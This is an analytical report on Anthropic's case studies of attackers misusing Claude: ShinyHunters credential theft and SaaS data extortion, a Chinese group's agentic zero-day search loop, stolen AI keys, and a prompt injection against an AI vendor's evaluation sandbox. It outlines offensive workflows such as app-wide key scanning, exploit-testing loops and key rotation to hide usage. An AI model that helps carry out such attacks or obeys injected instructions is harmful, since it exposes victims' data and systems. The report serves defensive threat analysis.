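The criminals in the GTG-50014 case mostly signed in with real credentials, so they had less need than the Russian-linked spies for malware that evades detection. They collected large numbers of passwords, keys and tokens, tested which ones worked, and used them to copy data for extortion or resale. The thefts that affected the most organisations went through software companies that hold many customers' data. Claude helped the criminals understand unfamiliar systems, widen their access and build tools for copying the data.

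### ShinyHunters and its affiliates

According to MITRE's *ShinyHunters* (2026), the collective has been active since at least 2019. It steals login details and personal data, which it sells or threatens to leak unless the victim pays. The group has called, texted and emailed victims' employees to demand Bitcoin within 72 hours. Traditional ransomware locks a company's files, so a company with good backups may recover without paying, but backups can't stop criminals from leaking data they have already copied.

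The FBI connects the group with over 140 breaches, and with extortion payments totalling $70 million or more, according to *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches* (Ticong, 2026).

ShinyHunters' membership is hard to establish. *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters*, a history of the group by the security company Sekoia, describes a brand that several separate clusters of criminals now share. This helps explain why the name has survived years of arrests. Someone can also use the name without the others' approval. In April 2026, an attacker claimed a breach of the web hosting company Vercel as ShinyHunters, and the group's leaders denied any involvement.

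Anthropic concludes from similar methods and aims that the separate clusters of suspected affiliates in GTG-50014 were "part of the same overall operation". These similarities are weak evidence on their own, because criminals copy each other and several of the methods were already public. Sekoia's description of ShinyHunters as a shared brand would explain them just as well.

Anthropic gives aliases for one operator, a French speaker who went by frkoo, MeowSHA and blazespider. As far as the case study shows, other affiliates carried out the large thefts through software providers described below.

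### Finding and testing credentials

Most of the intrusions began with a compromised credential. The affiliates also scanned the internet for vulnerable systems, sent phishing messages, imitated companies' web domains and phoned employees to persuade them to give access. MITRE records that ShinyHunters used Bland AI, a service for automated phone conversations, to plan what to say in different situations on such calls.

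frkoo looked for credentials inside Android apps. Developers sometimes write a secret key directly into an app so that it can connect to a database or another online service. Everyone who installs the app then receives a copy of the key, and anyone who knows how to unpack an app can look for it.

frkoo automated the search:

1. Ten servers rented from Amazon downloaded 1.8 million different apps from several app stores.
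2. The servers converted the apps back into readable code.
3. TruffleHog, a scanner that companies also use to check their own code, searched for keys and passwords.
4. The system sent verified finds straight to a Telegram group, sorted into more than 100 types of source.

That is an average of 180,000 apps per server, far more than a person could inspect. But the search doesn't require a language model, since an ordinary scanner can find the many keys that have a recognisable format. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude wrote this pipeline, operated it, or both. Elsewhere it mentions a project that downloads every app on Google Play to look for session tokens, which could be frkoo's pipeline or another affiliate's.

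A second pipeline collected email addresses from organisations on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and continually produced stolen GitHub access tokens. These tokens can give access to private code, which may contain more keys. Together, the two pipelines supplied the first credentials for most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic links to frkoo, though Anthropic doesn't say how many breaches there were.

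The approach fits the group's history. MITRE lists searching companies' GitHub code for login details and keys as a known ShinyHunters technique. Sekoia argues that the group has switched each year to whatever kind of access was easiest to exploit on a large scale. Searching millions of apps fits that pattern because it takes little effort to find a few careless developers this way.

frkoo was careless too. They exposed the internet address of one of their own servers, several Telegram tokens and a proxy server with its login details written into the code. This last mistake is the same one that the pipeline looked for in other people's apps.

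Many credentials found this way have expired or open nothing of value, so the affiliates tested them before using or selling them. They checked cloud keys in batches, tried stolen tokens on live services, cracked passwords on their own machines and graded the results by resale value. Anthropic doesn't say which of these tests Claude carried out. An ordinary program can check whether a key works, so AI may have contributed more by writing such programs than by running the checks.

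### Widening access

A working credential may open only one account, so the affiliates used it to look for others. For example, they copied all the secrets stored in a group of servers and turned a limited token into one with administrator access. They also tampered with victims' automated systems for building and releasing software.

In one case, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. In another, they stole a business software company's data in bulk within hours of first gaining access.

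CyberScoop presents the ShinyHunters cases as showing how AI helps criminals work faster. That is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report how long the same attackers would take without AI. A skilled person with a powerful developer token might also need only a few hours without it. Either way, a security team that reviews its alerts the next morning would be too late.

### What "vibe hacking" means

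Anthropic writes that the affiliates' use of AI during intrusions and thefts often resembled "vibe hacking". The operator gives the AI a general goal, such as using a certain credential or retrieving data from a range of targets. The AI then examines the victim's systems, writes and runs scripts, summarises the results and tries again until it finishes the task. Very often, the operator may not understand the victim's systems and leaves the details to the AI. The term echoes "vibe coding", in which people describe the program they want and accept the AI's code without studying it.

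The term's meaning has shifted slightly. A year earlier, Anthropic (2025) used it for criminals who had coding agents carry out operations on victims' networks. The newer description adds that the goal is loosely defined and the operator has limited understanding. An expert who tells an agent exactly which commands to run would fit the older definition but not really the newer one.

This way of working suits criminals who attack whichever companies they have credentials for. These operators repeatedly entered systems they had never seen, and they could now leave Claude much of the work of finding the customer data and figuring out how to extract it.

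Anthropic concludes from this that "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works, is no longer viable. The cases support a narrower conclusion. Unusual systems evidently didn't protect these victims, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the AI failed to understand a system and the operators gave up. Obscurity was also a poor defence before AI, since a patient attacker could always learn how a system worked.

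### Why one software provider exposes its customers

Many companies pay for *software as a service* (SaaS), which runs on the provider's servers and which they use over the internet. Suppose the freight company from the invented attack uses such a service to send invoices. The provider's database then holds the freight company's customer list, along with the lists of every other company that uses the service. The provider may also hold a token for the freight company's email account, so it can send the invoices from there.

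An attacker who takes over the provider can copy the list and perhaps use the token without breaking into the freight company. The freight company's security staff may not notice, because they expect the provider to access the company's data. The attacker can then do the same to all of the provider's other customers.

One affiliate appeared to specialise in such attacks. After breaching a SaaS provider, the operators extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customer organisations. They then copied a session store, a service's record of its signed-in users. It contained more than 2,100 sets of tokens for Azure AD, Microsoft's sign-in system for organisations. The tokens came from more than 40 corporate tenants, the separate areas that organisations have within Microsoft's cloud. This took about 34 hours, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work.

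The average of about 62 token sets an hour isn't a good measure of how fast the agents worked, because an attacker can copy a whole session store at once and may have needed most of the 34 hours to reach it. The number of sets may also be higher than the number of people affected, because one person can have several sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens still worked or whether the operators used them. It is also unclear whether the 40 tenants were among the 200 customers.

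In another theft, the attacker got into a SaaS vendor through a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser through a website the user trusts. The attacker then gained higher privileges and copied data belonging to thousands of the vendor's customer organisations.

According to Anthropic, Claude helped the attacker find, understand and use the interfaces through which programs sign in to the vendor's service and request data. It helped create privileged tokens and convert them from one kind to another. It also helped build tools that exported data in bulk and collected it across many customers' accounts. The attacker already had access by then, and Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude helped find the scripting flaw.

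The Hacker News attributes the thefts through software providers to a single affiliate. Anthropic's report is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it, because it introduces the larger theft only as "a different compromise" by "the actor".

Thefts of this size happened before these cases. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a chat product that connects to its customers' Salesforce accounts, to take data from those accounts. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, and ShinyHunters claimed responsibility. The number of victims therefore depends heavily on how many customers the provider has. The number of people and the amount of time each theft required would better show what Claude added, but Anthropic gives only some of the times.

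### Copying and storing the data, keeping access and making money

The affiliates moved data out by uploading it to consumer cloud storage, sending it through Telegram, or downloading it in bulk through the victim's own interfaces. They sometimes gathered it first inside the victim's cloud account. Claude built export tools in at least one case, and in the more hands-off intrusions it wrote and ran the scripts that retrieved the data.

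The criminals then stored the stolen data for later use, keeping a separate collection for each victim. They also saved working keys and ran their own servers that made stolen databases available again. Anthropic's written account doesn't describe a specific role for Claude at this stage.

The affiliates also took steps to keep their access after a victim discovered the theft. They created new cloud keys in the victim's accounts, forged sessions and two-factor codes, and installed network backdoors. Changing only the stolen password would leave all of these in place. Claude also helped them create privileged tokens, which may have been useful for keeping access as well as widening it.

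A breached software provider was especially vulnerable to extortion, because the criminals could threaten to leak its customers' data along with its own. They could also use the stolen data to break into the customers' systems. They also profited by selling access, stealing money directly and collecting *bug bounties*, which companies pay to people who report security flaws in their products.

frkoo had a further business, an online shop for stolen payment cards. It displayed the cardholders' personal details and a map of their addresses. The same platform offered searchable data from several French breaches, including about 400,000 records from a telecoms company or internet provider with customers' bank details. The shop's web address imitated that of the French national police, although Anthropic thinks this was branding and not an attempt to trick visitors. AI helped here as a programmer,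 since frkoo continued developing the shop with an AI key stolen from a victim.

### What Anthropic observed and what the operators claimed

Anthropic doesn't name the victims. It presents most of the thefts as facts but attributes some of the more surprising details to the attackers.

| Target | What happened, or is said to have happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technology provider | Operators took over a terabyte of data, with millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identifiers among it, and placed it on a public website to press for a ransom | Anthropic's finding |
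| Airline | Operators got into systems holding tens of millions of passenger records | Anthropic's finding, which covers access but not theft |
| French retail chain | Operators compromised the company | Anthropic's finding |
| Energy company | Operators could remotely control the charging current of car chargers in customers' homes | Operators' claim |
| Two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted | Attacker collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 | Attacker's claim |

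The claim about car chargers would be the most serious if true, because only it involves control of physical equipment in people's homes. Anthropic doesn't report that the operators changed the current on any charger or that the energy company confirmed they could, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate what they could do to a victim.

The bounty claim is less dramatic and easier to believe, because an attacker who finds a flaw can both report it for a reward and use it to steal data. This attacker also appeared to collect other people's bug reports to learn about companies' weaknesses. However, the only stated source for the two bounty payments is the person who boasted of them.

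Anything ShinyHunters claims should be treated with caution because, according to Sekoia, the group's published figures have repeatedly been higher than what victim companies later confirmed. Anthropic's figures deserve more trust because it could see what the operators did with Claude and wasn't relying on a leak site. But it saw commands and their results, which are weaker evidence than a victim's records, and in the airline case a reader could easily mistake access to data for theft of it.

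### Arrests and possible victims

Police made several arrests in the weeks after Anthropic published its report. On 29 September 2026, the FBI and the Dutch police arrested a suspected member of ShinyHunters, according to Lynch's *Dutch National Police arrest member of group that claimed to have hacked FBI*. FBI Director Kash Patel described the suspect as "one of the alleged leaders". A week earlier, the group had claimed that it defaced the FBI's jobs website and stole data about the FBI's staff and applicants.

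DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *FBI warns ShinyHunters members to come forward after alleged leader’s arrest* that Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's Cyber Division, then urged the remaining members to come forward. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Net Closes Around ShinyHunters with Another FBI Arrest* that the FBI also arrested a Canadian cybersecurity executive in October.

These arrests don't show who was behind GTG-50014. Patel didn't identify the suspect, and Anthropic gives only aliases. The group has past links to France, where Sekoia mentions arrests in 2025 and victims with ties to the operators' nationality. frkoo also speaks French and dealt in French data, but that isn't enough to link them to the people arrested. The activity Anthropic describes also appears to be later, since Anthropic disrupted the operations between December 2025 and August 2026.

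The victims are just as difficult to identify. MITRE and Sekoia both document a 2026 ShinyHunters campaign that used a zero-day in Oracle PeopleSoft, software that companies and universities use for staff and student records. But Anthropic's case study doesn't mention PeopleSoft and mostly describes intrusions that began with credentials. More than 140 breaches have been linked to the group, so more than one could fit a description as broad as "a technology provider". A convincing match would need a victim that reported the same method of entry, at the same time, with similar losses.

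## How did a Chinese-speaking group automate the search for software flaws?

GTG-10007 had AI agents search for unknown flaws in security software and network equipment, and the agents kept searching while the people running them were away. The ShinyHunters affiliates mostly got in with credentials they had found, whereas this group also tried to create its own ways in, and Anthropic reports that it had some success. The most quoted figure, "more than a dozen possible zero day findings in a single month", refers to suspected flaws, and Anthropic doesn't say how many were real.

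### The operators and their targets

Anthropic found that the group's two undergraduates were studying in a school of computer and communication engineering at a university in Hunan, the province where the operators probably lived. One had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing at another, QiAnXin, for a job in offensive cyber operations. Anthropic doesn't suggest that either company was involved.

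The group's roughly fifty targets included schools, shops, hospitals, banks, manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic describes three cases in which it got something:

- It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education technology company.
- It got into a retail company's live systems and showed that it could change them.
- It retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

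The team ran several projects at once with shared tools and servers. Some agents looked for flaws, while others mapped foreign government networks, developed malware or collected public documents.

Anthropic calls an automated research operation like this an "exploit foundry" and says that several threat actors had built one. It argues that attackers were once limited by a shortage of working exploits, which a foundry addresses, and by a shortage of people skilled enough to use them.

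### How the research loop worked

Companies that make firewalls and security software rarely publish their source code, so outsiders usually have only the finished program, which consists of machine instructions. A *decompiler* turns these back into something like source code, but without most of the names the programmers chose or any of their comments. An expert can take weeks to work out what such code does.

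GTG-10007 gave much of this reading to Claude. In general terms, the loop had four steps:

1. An agent read the decompiled code and worked out how the parts of the product fitted together.
2. It proposed a flaw, drawing on the group's own notes and on published examples of earlier flaws.
3. It wrote code to exploit the suspected flaw and tried it on a copy of the product in the group's lab.
4. If the attempt failed, the agent revised the code and tried again. If it worked, the exploit went into the group's private collection.

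The lab test matters most, because a model can describe a convincing flaw that doesn't exist. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) measured how much difference testing makes. The researchers gave AI agents 20 Windows components without source code and asked them to find one family of memory errors. Claude Code, using the model Opus 4.6 and basic reading tools, found 49 of 64 vulnerable functions and wrongly reported 17 others. It then had to prove 40 cases by making the program crash, but proved none because it couldn't run its tests and see what happened. The researchers' own system, SLYP, used the same model with tools for running and debugging tests, and proved 27.

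The finding scores probably overstate the agents' ability, because the 64 functions were ones that the agents or earlier researchers had already found. Flaws that everybody missed didn't lower the scores. The gap between none and 27 is more informative. It suggests that GTG-10007's lab and tools contributed a lot to whatever the group achieved, and that the same model would have been much less useful in an ordinary chat window.

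### Memory and parallel agents

A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. Lee and colleagues note that decompiling a single function can produce thousands of tokens, the pieces of words that models process, and a product may have thousands of functions. Without some kind of memory, an agent would lose its early findings long before it finished analyzing the product.

SLYP deals with this by saving each finding in a file and keeping a short index that the agent sees at every step. The agent can then look up what it learned about a function hours earlier without reading the code again. GTG-10007 also kept a memory between sessions, which held target lists, stolen credentials, standing instructions and the state of each intrusion.

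Running agents in parallel saves time. The group's lead agent could, for example, give each component of a product to a different subagent. If the components are separate enough, thirty agents might read in a day what would take one agent a month.

Both methods can also spread mistakes. If an agent saves a false conclusion, later sessions may build on it, and thirty agents can produce thirty times as many false leads. GTG-10007 told its agents to require evidence for each flaw, and SLYP has its agent recheck tentative conclusions after condensing its notes. Lee and colleagues didn't test memory separately from the rest of their software, so how much memory helps can't be determined from their results.

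### What did the group actually find?

Anthropic describes the group's results at four levels of certainty, which are easy to confuse.

| Level | What Anthropic reports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaw | More than a dozen in a month, from one workflow studying network appliances | How many were real |
| Flaw confirmed in the group's lab | "Multiple" unknown flaws in a major security product | The number, the product and whether anyone else confirmed them |
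| Working exploit | Exploits for several families of network and security appliances | Whether the flaws were new or already public |
| Use on a real target | Attempts against the same appliances at multiple government organisations | Which exploits the group used and whether any attempt succeeded |

The counts cover different kinds of products. The dozen possible findings concern network appliances, such as the devices that connect an office to the internet, while the confirmed flaws were in software that detects intrusions. Press accounts cite different rows. Martin writes that the group found several zero-days in a security product, and CyberScoop reports more than a dozen potential ones in a month. Both are close to Anthropic's wording, but a reader who combines them could easily conclude that the group had a dozen proven zero-days.

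The agents looked up published examples of earlier attacks, so some of the working exploits may have used known flaws that many customers hadn't fixed. Such exploits can be just as useful to an attacker, but they wouldn't show that AI had discovered new flaws. Anthropic says the group attacked the same appliances, but doesn't say it used the new exploits to do so.

Outsiders can't check any of this, because Anthropic doesn't name the products. It also doesn't say whether it tested the flaws itself or whether the manufacturers have fixed them.

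#### How many of a dozen might be real?

A suspected flaw can fail for several reasons. The agent may have misread the code, or an attacker may have no way to reach the faulty part. Someone may also have reported the flaw already. Rates from other projects give a rough idea of how much this matters:

- In Lee and colleagues' test, about 26% of the functions that Claude Code reported were false alarms. At that rate, roughly nine of a dozen findings would be real.
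- SLYP's false alarm rate with the same model was about 6%, which would leave eleven.
- Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recounts what happened when Anthropic's more capable Mythos model examined curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The maintainer confirmed one vulnerability out of five reports. At that rate, only two or three of the dozen would be real.

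None of these projects studied network appliances, and five reports are far too few to give a reliable rate. Still, the range is wide enough that a "possible" flaw can't be assumed to be real.

### How well does AI find flaws elsewhere?

The claim that Claude found a dozen possible flaws in a month is easy to believe, because researchers using similar models have found more. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated 14 of them as high severity. Lee and colleagues found 39 zero-days in Windows and reported them to Microsoft, which has so far given 23 of them official identifiers.

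Those projects had expert supervision, and the Firefox team had the source code. But *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a process much like GTG-10007's, used on a wide range of software, some of it closed-source. AI agents studied the target, chose where to look, proposed flaws and tested them. The researchers found about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and more than 20 of the bugs have official identifiers. One bug had gone undetected through more than four years of automated testing and human review. The researchers used generally available models, including Opus 4.6, none of them specialised in security.

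Building a working exploit is harder than finding a flaw. Ben Asher and colleagues had Claude try several hundred times to turn the Firefox flaws into exploits, at a cost of about $4,000. It succeeded in two cases, and only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections. Bajaj and colleagues' agent tried to exploit the bug that had survived for four years, but was stuck on one obstacle for two days until a human expert found a way around it. The agent then completed most of the remaining steps with some further guidance.

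GTG-10007's exploits are still plausible. The difficulty of writing an exploit depends on how well the target is protected, and Bajaj and colleagues mention an AI model that wrote one by itself for FreeBSD, an operating system that lacks two common defences by default. An old network appliance may be easier to attack than a current browser. The operators could also have helped at the difficult points, as the Linux researchers did. Anthropic reports that the operators spent much of their time on development, but not how often they helped an agent that was stuck.

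#### Why raw counts mislead

Anthropic ran the largest public test of AI flaw-finding. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 that the model rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% of these to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

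Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's public record of these findings in September. By then it listed more than 26,000, including 202 marked as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. The number of fixes is small mostly because checking and reporting so many flaws takes people a long time, so it doesn't mean the rest are false. The withdrawals are more worrying, and Garrity doubts Anthropic's accuracy figures. Schneier (2026) had already complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic was withholding the details.

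GTG-10007 had an easier job than these reviewers in one respect, because it needed only a few usable flaws and could discard the rest, while a company defending its software has to deal with every serious one.

#### Other attackers doing the same

Google has seen similar activity, which makes Anthropic's account more credible but doesn't confirm this case. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a state-linked group that used Google's Gemini to look for flaws in router software. A suspected Chinese group combined several agents with a persistent memory in operations against a Japanese technology company. Other attackers experimented with a Claude skill containing more than 85,000 past flaws, similar to the notes that GTG-10007's agents consulted.

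Google also found a zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. It let an attacker who already had a valid password get past two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. Google had the exploit and could work with the software's maker, so this case is better established than anything in the table above. The evidence that AI wrote it is mostly stylistic, including a severity score that the model seems to have made up.

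### Did the group break into anything outside China?

Anthropic says that the group "concentrated hands-on efforts exclusively on domestic China victims". But it also says the group retrieved citizen records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Both can be true only if taking those records didn't count as hands-on work.

Perhaps agents took the records without an operator directing them. This fits the sentence best, because Anthropic contrasts the hands-on work with "AI workflows" that had targets around the world. But such a theft of foreign government data would be remarkable, and it would be odd for Anthropic to mention it so briefly. The agency may instead have left the records exposed, so that nobody had to break in, or the word "exclusively" may be too strong.

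Anthropic doesn't give the retailer's or the education company's country. But given the statement, the retailer was probably Chinese, because moving around a company's internal systems is hands-on work by most definitions. Perhaps the education company was Chinese too. If both were, two of the three successes Anthropic describes in an "espionage operation" were against companies in the operators' own country.

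### The collection fleet

The group's clearest intelligence work was collecting public information, which didn't involve breaking into anything. Thirteen agents ran on a schedule and downloaded material such as US military and government web pages, contract notices and social media posts. Anthropic says the group also gathered military doctrine, regional defence news and policy papers.

Other software summarised and scored each item and presented it in the style of an intelligence report. The summaries then went to a portal for distribution. Nobody had to start each round, and Anthropic uses the fleet as an example of AI working with no human in the loop.

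Each document was public, so the fleet was useful because it could process more of them than a few analysts could and detect what had changed. Anthropic doesn't report how much the agents collected or whether the summaries were any good. Companies that monitor the news run similar systems, but this one stands out for its choice of subjects and for its portal, which suggests the operators expected someone to read the results.

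### Spies, contractors or students?

Anthropic calls GTG-10007 an espionage operation and says its collection matched "state intelligence priorities". It doesn't name an agency or say that one gave the orders. It also doesn't cite any outside attribution, although it did for the Russian-linked group.

The best evidence for espionage is the fleet and the reconnaissance of government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. The group's interest in network appliances is also consistent with espionage. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes a sustained focus on such equipment among Chinese state-sponsored groups, because access through it tends to last and is hard to detect. But criminals attack the same devices for the same reasons, so this interest is weak evidence by itself.

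The Chinese victims are harder to explain as foreign espionage. Students might practise on local companies, and a private collection of exploits would impress an employer hiring for offensive work. Students' personal data can also be sold. Running agents day and night doesn't prove a government was paying, either. According to ChinaTalk, students and individual developers in China can buy access to Anthropic's models through resellers for as little as a tenth of the official price, though Anthropic doesn't say how this group got its access.

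The student explanation also has a problem, because a fleet that reads US military contract notices is an odd project to build for a job interview. Only two of the operators are known to be undergraduates, and the others may have had different reasons for taking part.

If the group was a contractor, that would explain more of the evidence. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that China's Ministry of State Security often hires contractors for its operations. One of them, i-SOON, created a hacking competition to attract talent, according to Lawfare. A small contractor might well employ students, sell summaries through a portal and have customers interested in Chinese companies as well as foreign governments. A team hoping to win such contracts might look much the same.

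Private and state work also aren't fully separate in China. USCC describes rules that require researchers to report flaws to the government before they tell the manufacturer, and says the ministry exploits some of the flaws it receives. A state operation could therefore use a flaw found by a student who never worked for the state. Anthropic doesn't say whether GTG-10007 reported the flaws it found to anyone. The most useful missing evidence is a list of who had logins to the portal, which would show whom the group was collecting for.

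## Why and how did attackers steal access to AI models?

Running AI agents for days costs money and leaves a trail to whoever pays for the account. Several groups in Anthropic's report avoided both problems by using other people's access. They found API keys customers had accidentally exposed, took keys during break-ins, or tricked people into installing software that stole their login details.

Anthropic lists three things that an attacker gains from a stolen key or account:

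- **Loot.** Stolen AI access has established markets, so the attacker can sell it.
- **Compute.** The attacker's agents run at the owner's expense.
- **Cover.** In the AI company's records, the attacker's requests appear under the owner's name.

Some criminal groups now steal only AI access. They often sell it to brokers, who supply fraudulent resellers. A reseller runs its customers' requests on a stolen key until the key's allowance runs out, then switches to another. Other attackers buy keys from the same brokers for their own operations.

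The three gains can conflict. If a reseller shares a key among hundreds of customers, the owner gets a large bill and will probably notice. An attacker who mainly wants cover has to use the key sparingly or spread the work over many keys.

### Where the keys came from

The stolen access that resellers sell most often comes from keys that customers left in public code, mobile apps, websites, chatbots or containers, according to Anthropic. A container is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, and developers often publish them for others to use. Criminals constantly search all of these places for keys.

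The ShinyHunters affiliates also stole AI keys during their break-ins. They used one key for roughly three weeks to compromise the French retail chain, probe an identity service for blockchain users and continue attacking a nonprofit they had already breached. frkoo's work on the payment card shop also relied on a stolen AI key. If it was the same key, that would be stronger evidence of a link between frkoo and the other affiliates than their similar methods are. Anthropic's report doesn't make clear whether one person did all of this.

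Three weeks is a long time for a stolen key to keep working. The owner may not have been checking the bill, or the affiliates may have used the key too little to stand out. Anthropic also writes that the affiliates stole victims' AI keys from the victims' software vendors. A company could therefore have its key stolen without anyone breaking into its own network.

Anthropic says that the keys in the ShinyHunters and GTG-50020 cases came from customers' environments, and that neither group compromised Anthropic's systems. It doesn't say this about the other two groups, but the thefts it describes in those cases also happened on the customers' side. Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's claim, but it is plausible because attackers had easier ways to get keys than breaking into an AI company.

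### GTG-50029: a hacktivist using other people's keys

GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause. In spring 2026 this person used Claude against European political parties, media, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic reports that the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys.

The hacktivist built a tool that scanned public containers for keys and tested whether they worked. The tool then rotated the campaign's requests among the working keys, which mixed those requests with the real owners' own. This probably also kept the extra cost for each owner small.

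With free access to AI, the hacktivist could afford to have several agents do reconnaissance, review code and check each other's findings. Their main way into targets was a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites. The flaw was a race condition, which an attacker exploits by acting at just the right moment, and it let the hacktivist create an administrator account without a valid login. They used Claude to develop and debug the exploit and to set up a lab for testing it. The exploit worked on at least four victims' websites.

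Other break-ins relied on victims' mistakes. One platform for managing political campaigns had a search function exposed to the internet. The hacktivist told agents to query it repeatedly, and they copied about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions.

On another victim's website, the hacktivist hid a back door among the font files and captured login details as people entered them. They also infected the backups, so restoring from one would have brought the infection back. At a media outlet, they added a script that profiled the browsers of thousands of readers to find the editorial staff, whose passwords and sessions could give access to the outlet's internal systems.

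The hacktivist tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14 of them. By Anthropic's estimate they took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases, which held:

- records of party members and donors
- a mailbox with 15,000 messages
- data from a payment provider
- student applications, some of them from minors.

#### The doxxing site

The hacktivist used some of this material to build *fafsearch*, a search engine for doxxing, which means publishing people's private information to expose or intimidate them. They loaded it with tens of millions of rows from data breaches carried out by other people, including national health identifiers and information from justice systems, and added data they had stolen themselves. They published it on anonymous dark-web sites, where visitors could look up people linked to the targeted political movement by name.

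Combining the leaks made the site more harmful than the separate leaks. A leaked health record usually doesn't reveal someone's politics, and a party's member list may not contain a current phone number. The site converted phone and identity numbers to a common format so it could match records of the same person across leaks. Ordinary software can do this matching once someone has written it. The AI helped one person write a large, well-tested program that would normally take a team.

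Anthropic doesn't name the political movement. The site's name may be a clue, because "faf" is French slang for someone on the far right.

### GTG-50020: thirty AI companies in four days

Before it targeted AI companies, the Russian-speaking group GTG-50020 attacked hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. In one case, it copied about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, through extortion or possibly a sale. Anthropic also found that the group created large numbers of verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. It ran fake identity-check pages where victims completed a real check while the group copied their documents and took over the verified session.

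The group then attacked an AI vendor's automated evaluation *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running tests. It used *prompt injection*, putting instructions into material that an AI model reads so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. The group obtained the credentials held in the sandbox, including the vendor's working keys for several AI providers. A sandbox can keep a test from damaging other systems, but it didn't protect these keys because the vendor had stored them inside it.

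Anthropic saw multiple attackers use prompt injection to steal keys from services built on LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to many AI models. Such a program is a tempting target because one attack can yield keys for several providers.

GTG-50020's software switched to the vendor's keys as soon as it had them. The group then used those keys to keep attacking the vendor and to attack unrelated targets, and the vendor paid for that use.

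Next the group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days by reusing one method that had worked and adapting it slightly for each company. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the thirty lost keys or data.

#### The attempt to reach an unreleased model

The group said it wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. It tried more than a dozen ways to get it, and all failed. Smaller AI companies were a reasonable place to look, because some evaluate new models or belong to programmes that give selected customers access to restricted ones.

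Anthropic doesn't explain the failures. Perhaps the group was unlucky in its choice of targets and none of the companies had access to the model, or perhaps Anthropic's controls worked and the stolen keys gave access only to released models. The case is therefore good evidence that criminals want unreleased models, but it is little help in judging how well Anthropic and its partners protect them.

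### GTG-50021: fake discount access to Claude

GTG-50021 stole access from its own customers, so it didn't have to search for exposed keys. The Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, one of whose members used the alias "kl1zy", offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different AI model. The service's software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers (Anthropic).

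Customers paid for a model they didn't get and could also lose their Claude accounts. The scheme worked best on existing Claude users who wanted more usage for less money, since people without an account had no Anthropic login to steal.

Anthropic describes a similar scheme without giving the attacker a group number. The fake reseller got visitors to install programs that often imitated well-known AI tools, including Claude Code. These programs collected all the passwords and session tokens on the device, not just those for AI services. They also kept running, so when a victim replaced a stolen key or signed in again, the attacker received the new credentials. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether GTG-50021's program did the same.

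The group used Claude's name to attract victims and sold their accounts. Unlike in the other cases, Anthropic doesn't describe the attackers using Claude to commit their crimes. The case is evidence of a market for AI access, but not that AI can carry out attacks.

#### Do other resellers deliver the model they sell?

Two studies from 2026 suggest that buyers of unofficial access often get something other than the official model. Neither study shows that the resellers used stolen keys.

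*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. The operators of 15 services didn't clearly disclose their identity. The team tested three services in depth, checking 24 connections sold under model names such as GPT-5 and Gemini. For 11 of them, the answers didn't match the named model's characteristic pattern. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through the official service but about 37% through the unofficial ones.

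Claude wasn't among those models, but *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers of Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Seven of the ten that charged less than the official price behaved differently from the official model, as did two of the other ten. With so few services, the difference between the price groups could be due to chance. A reseller may also have changed the instructions or settings instead of the model, so the researchers don't accuse anyone of fraud.

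Five of the 20 services also reported thousands more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. Resellers charge by the token, so customers can end up paying more than the advertised price suggests. The researchers could check the account balance at one of these five services, and it had charged them for the extra tokens.

Wu and colleagues confirmed no malicious additions in the 3,332 answers they screened. But they only sent requests and examined the answers, so their result doesn't rule out thefts like those of GTG-50021, which stole credentials through a program its customers installed. They also left out services that accept only cryptocurrency, which criminals might prefer.

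### How large is the trade in stolen AI access?

The available figures cover only parts of the trade. The best evidence of what it costs victims comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026. *LLMjacking* means using someone else's access to large language models (LLMs) without permission. The report draws on cases in which companies called in Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

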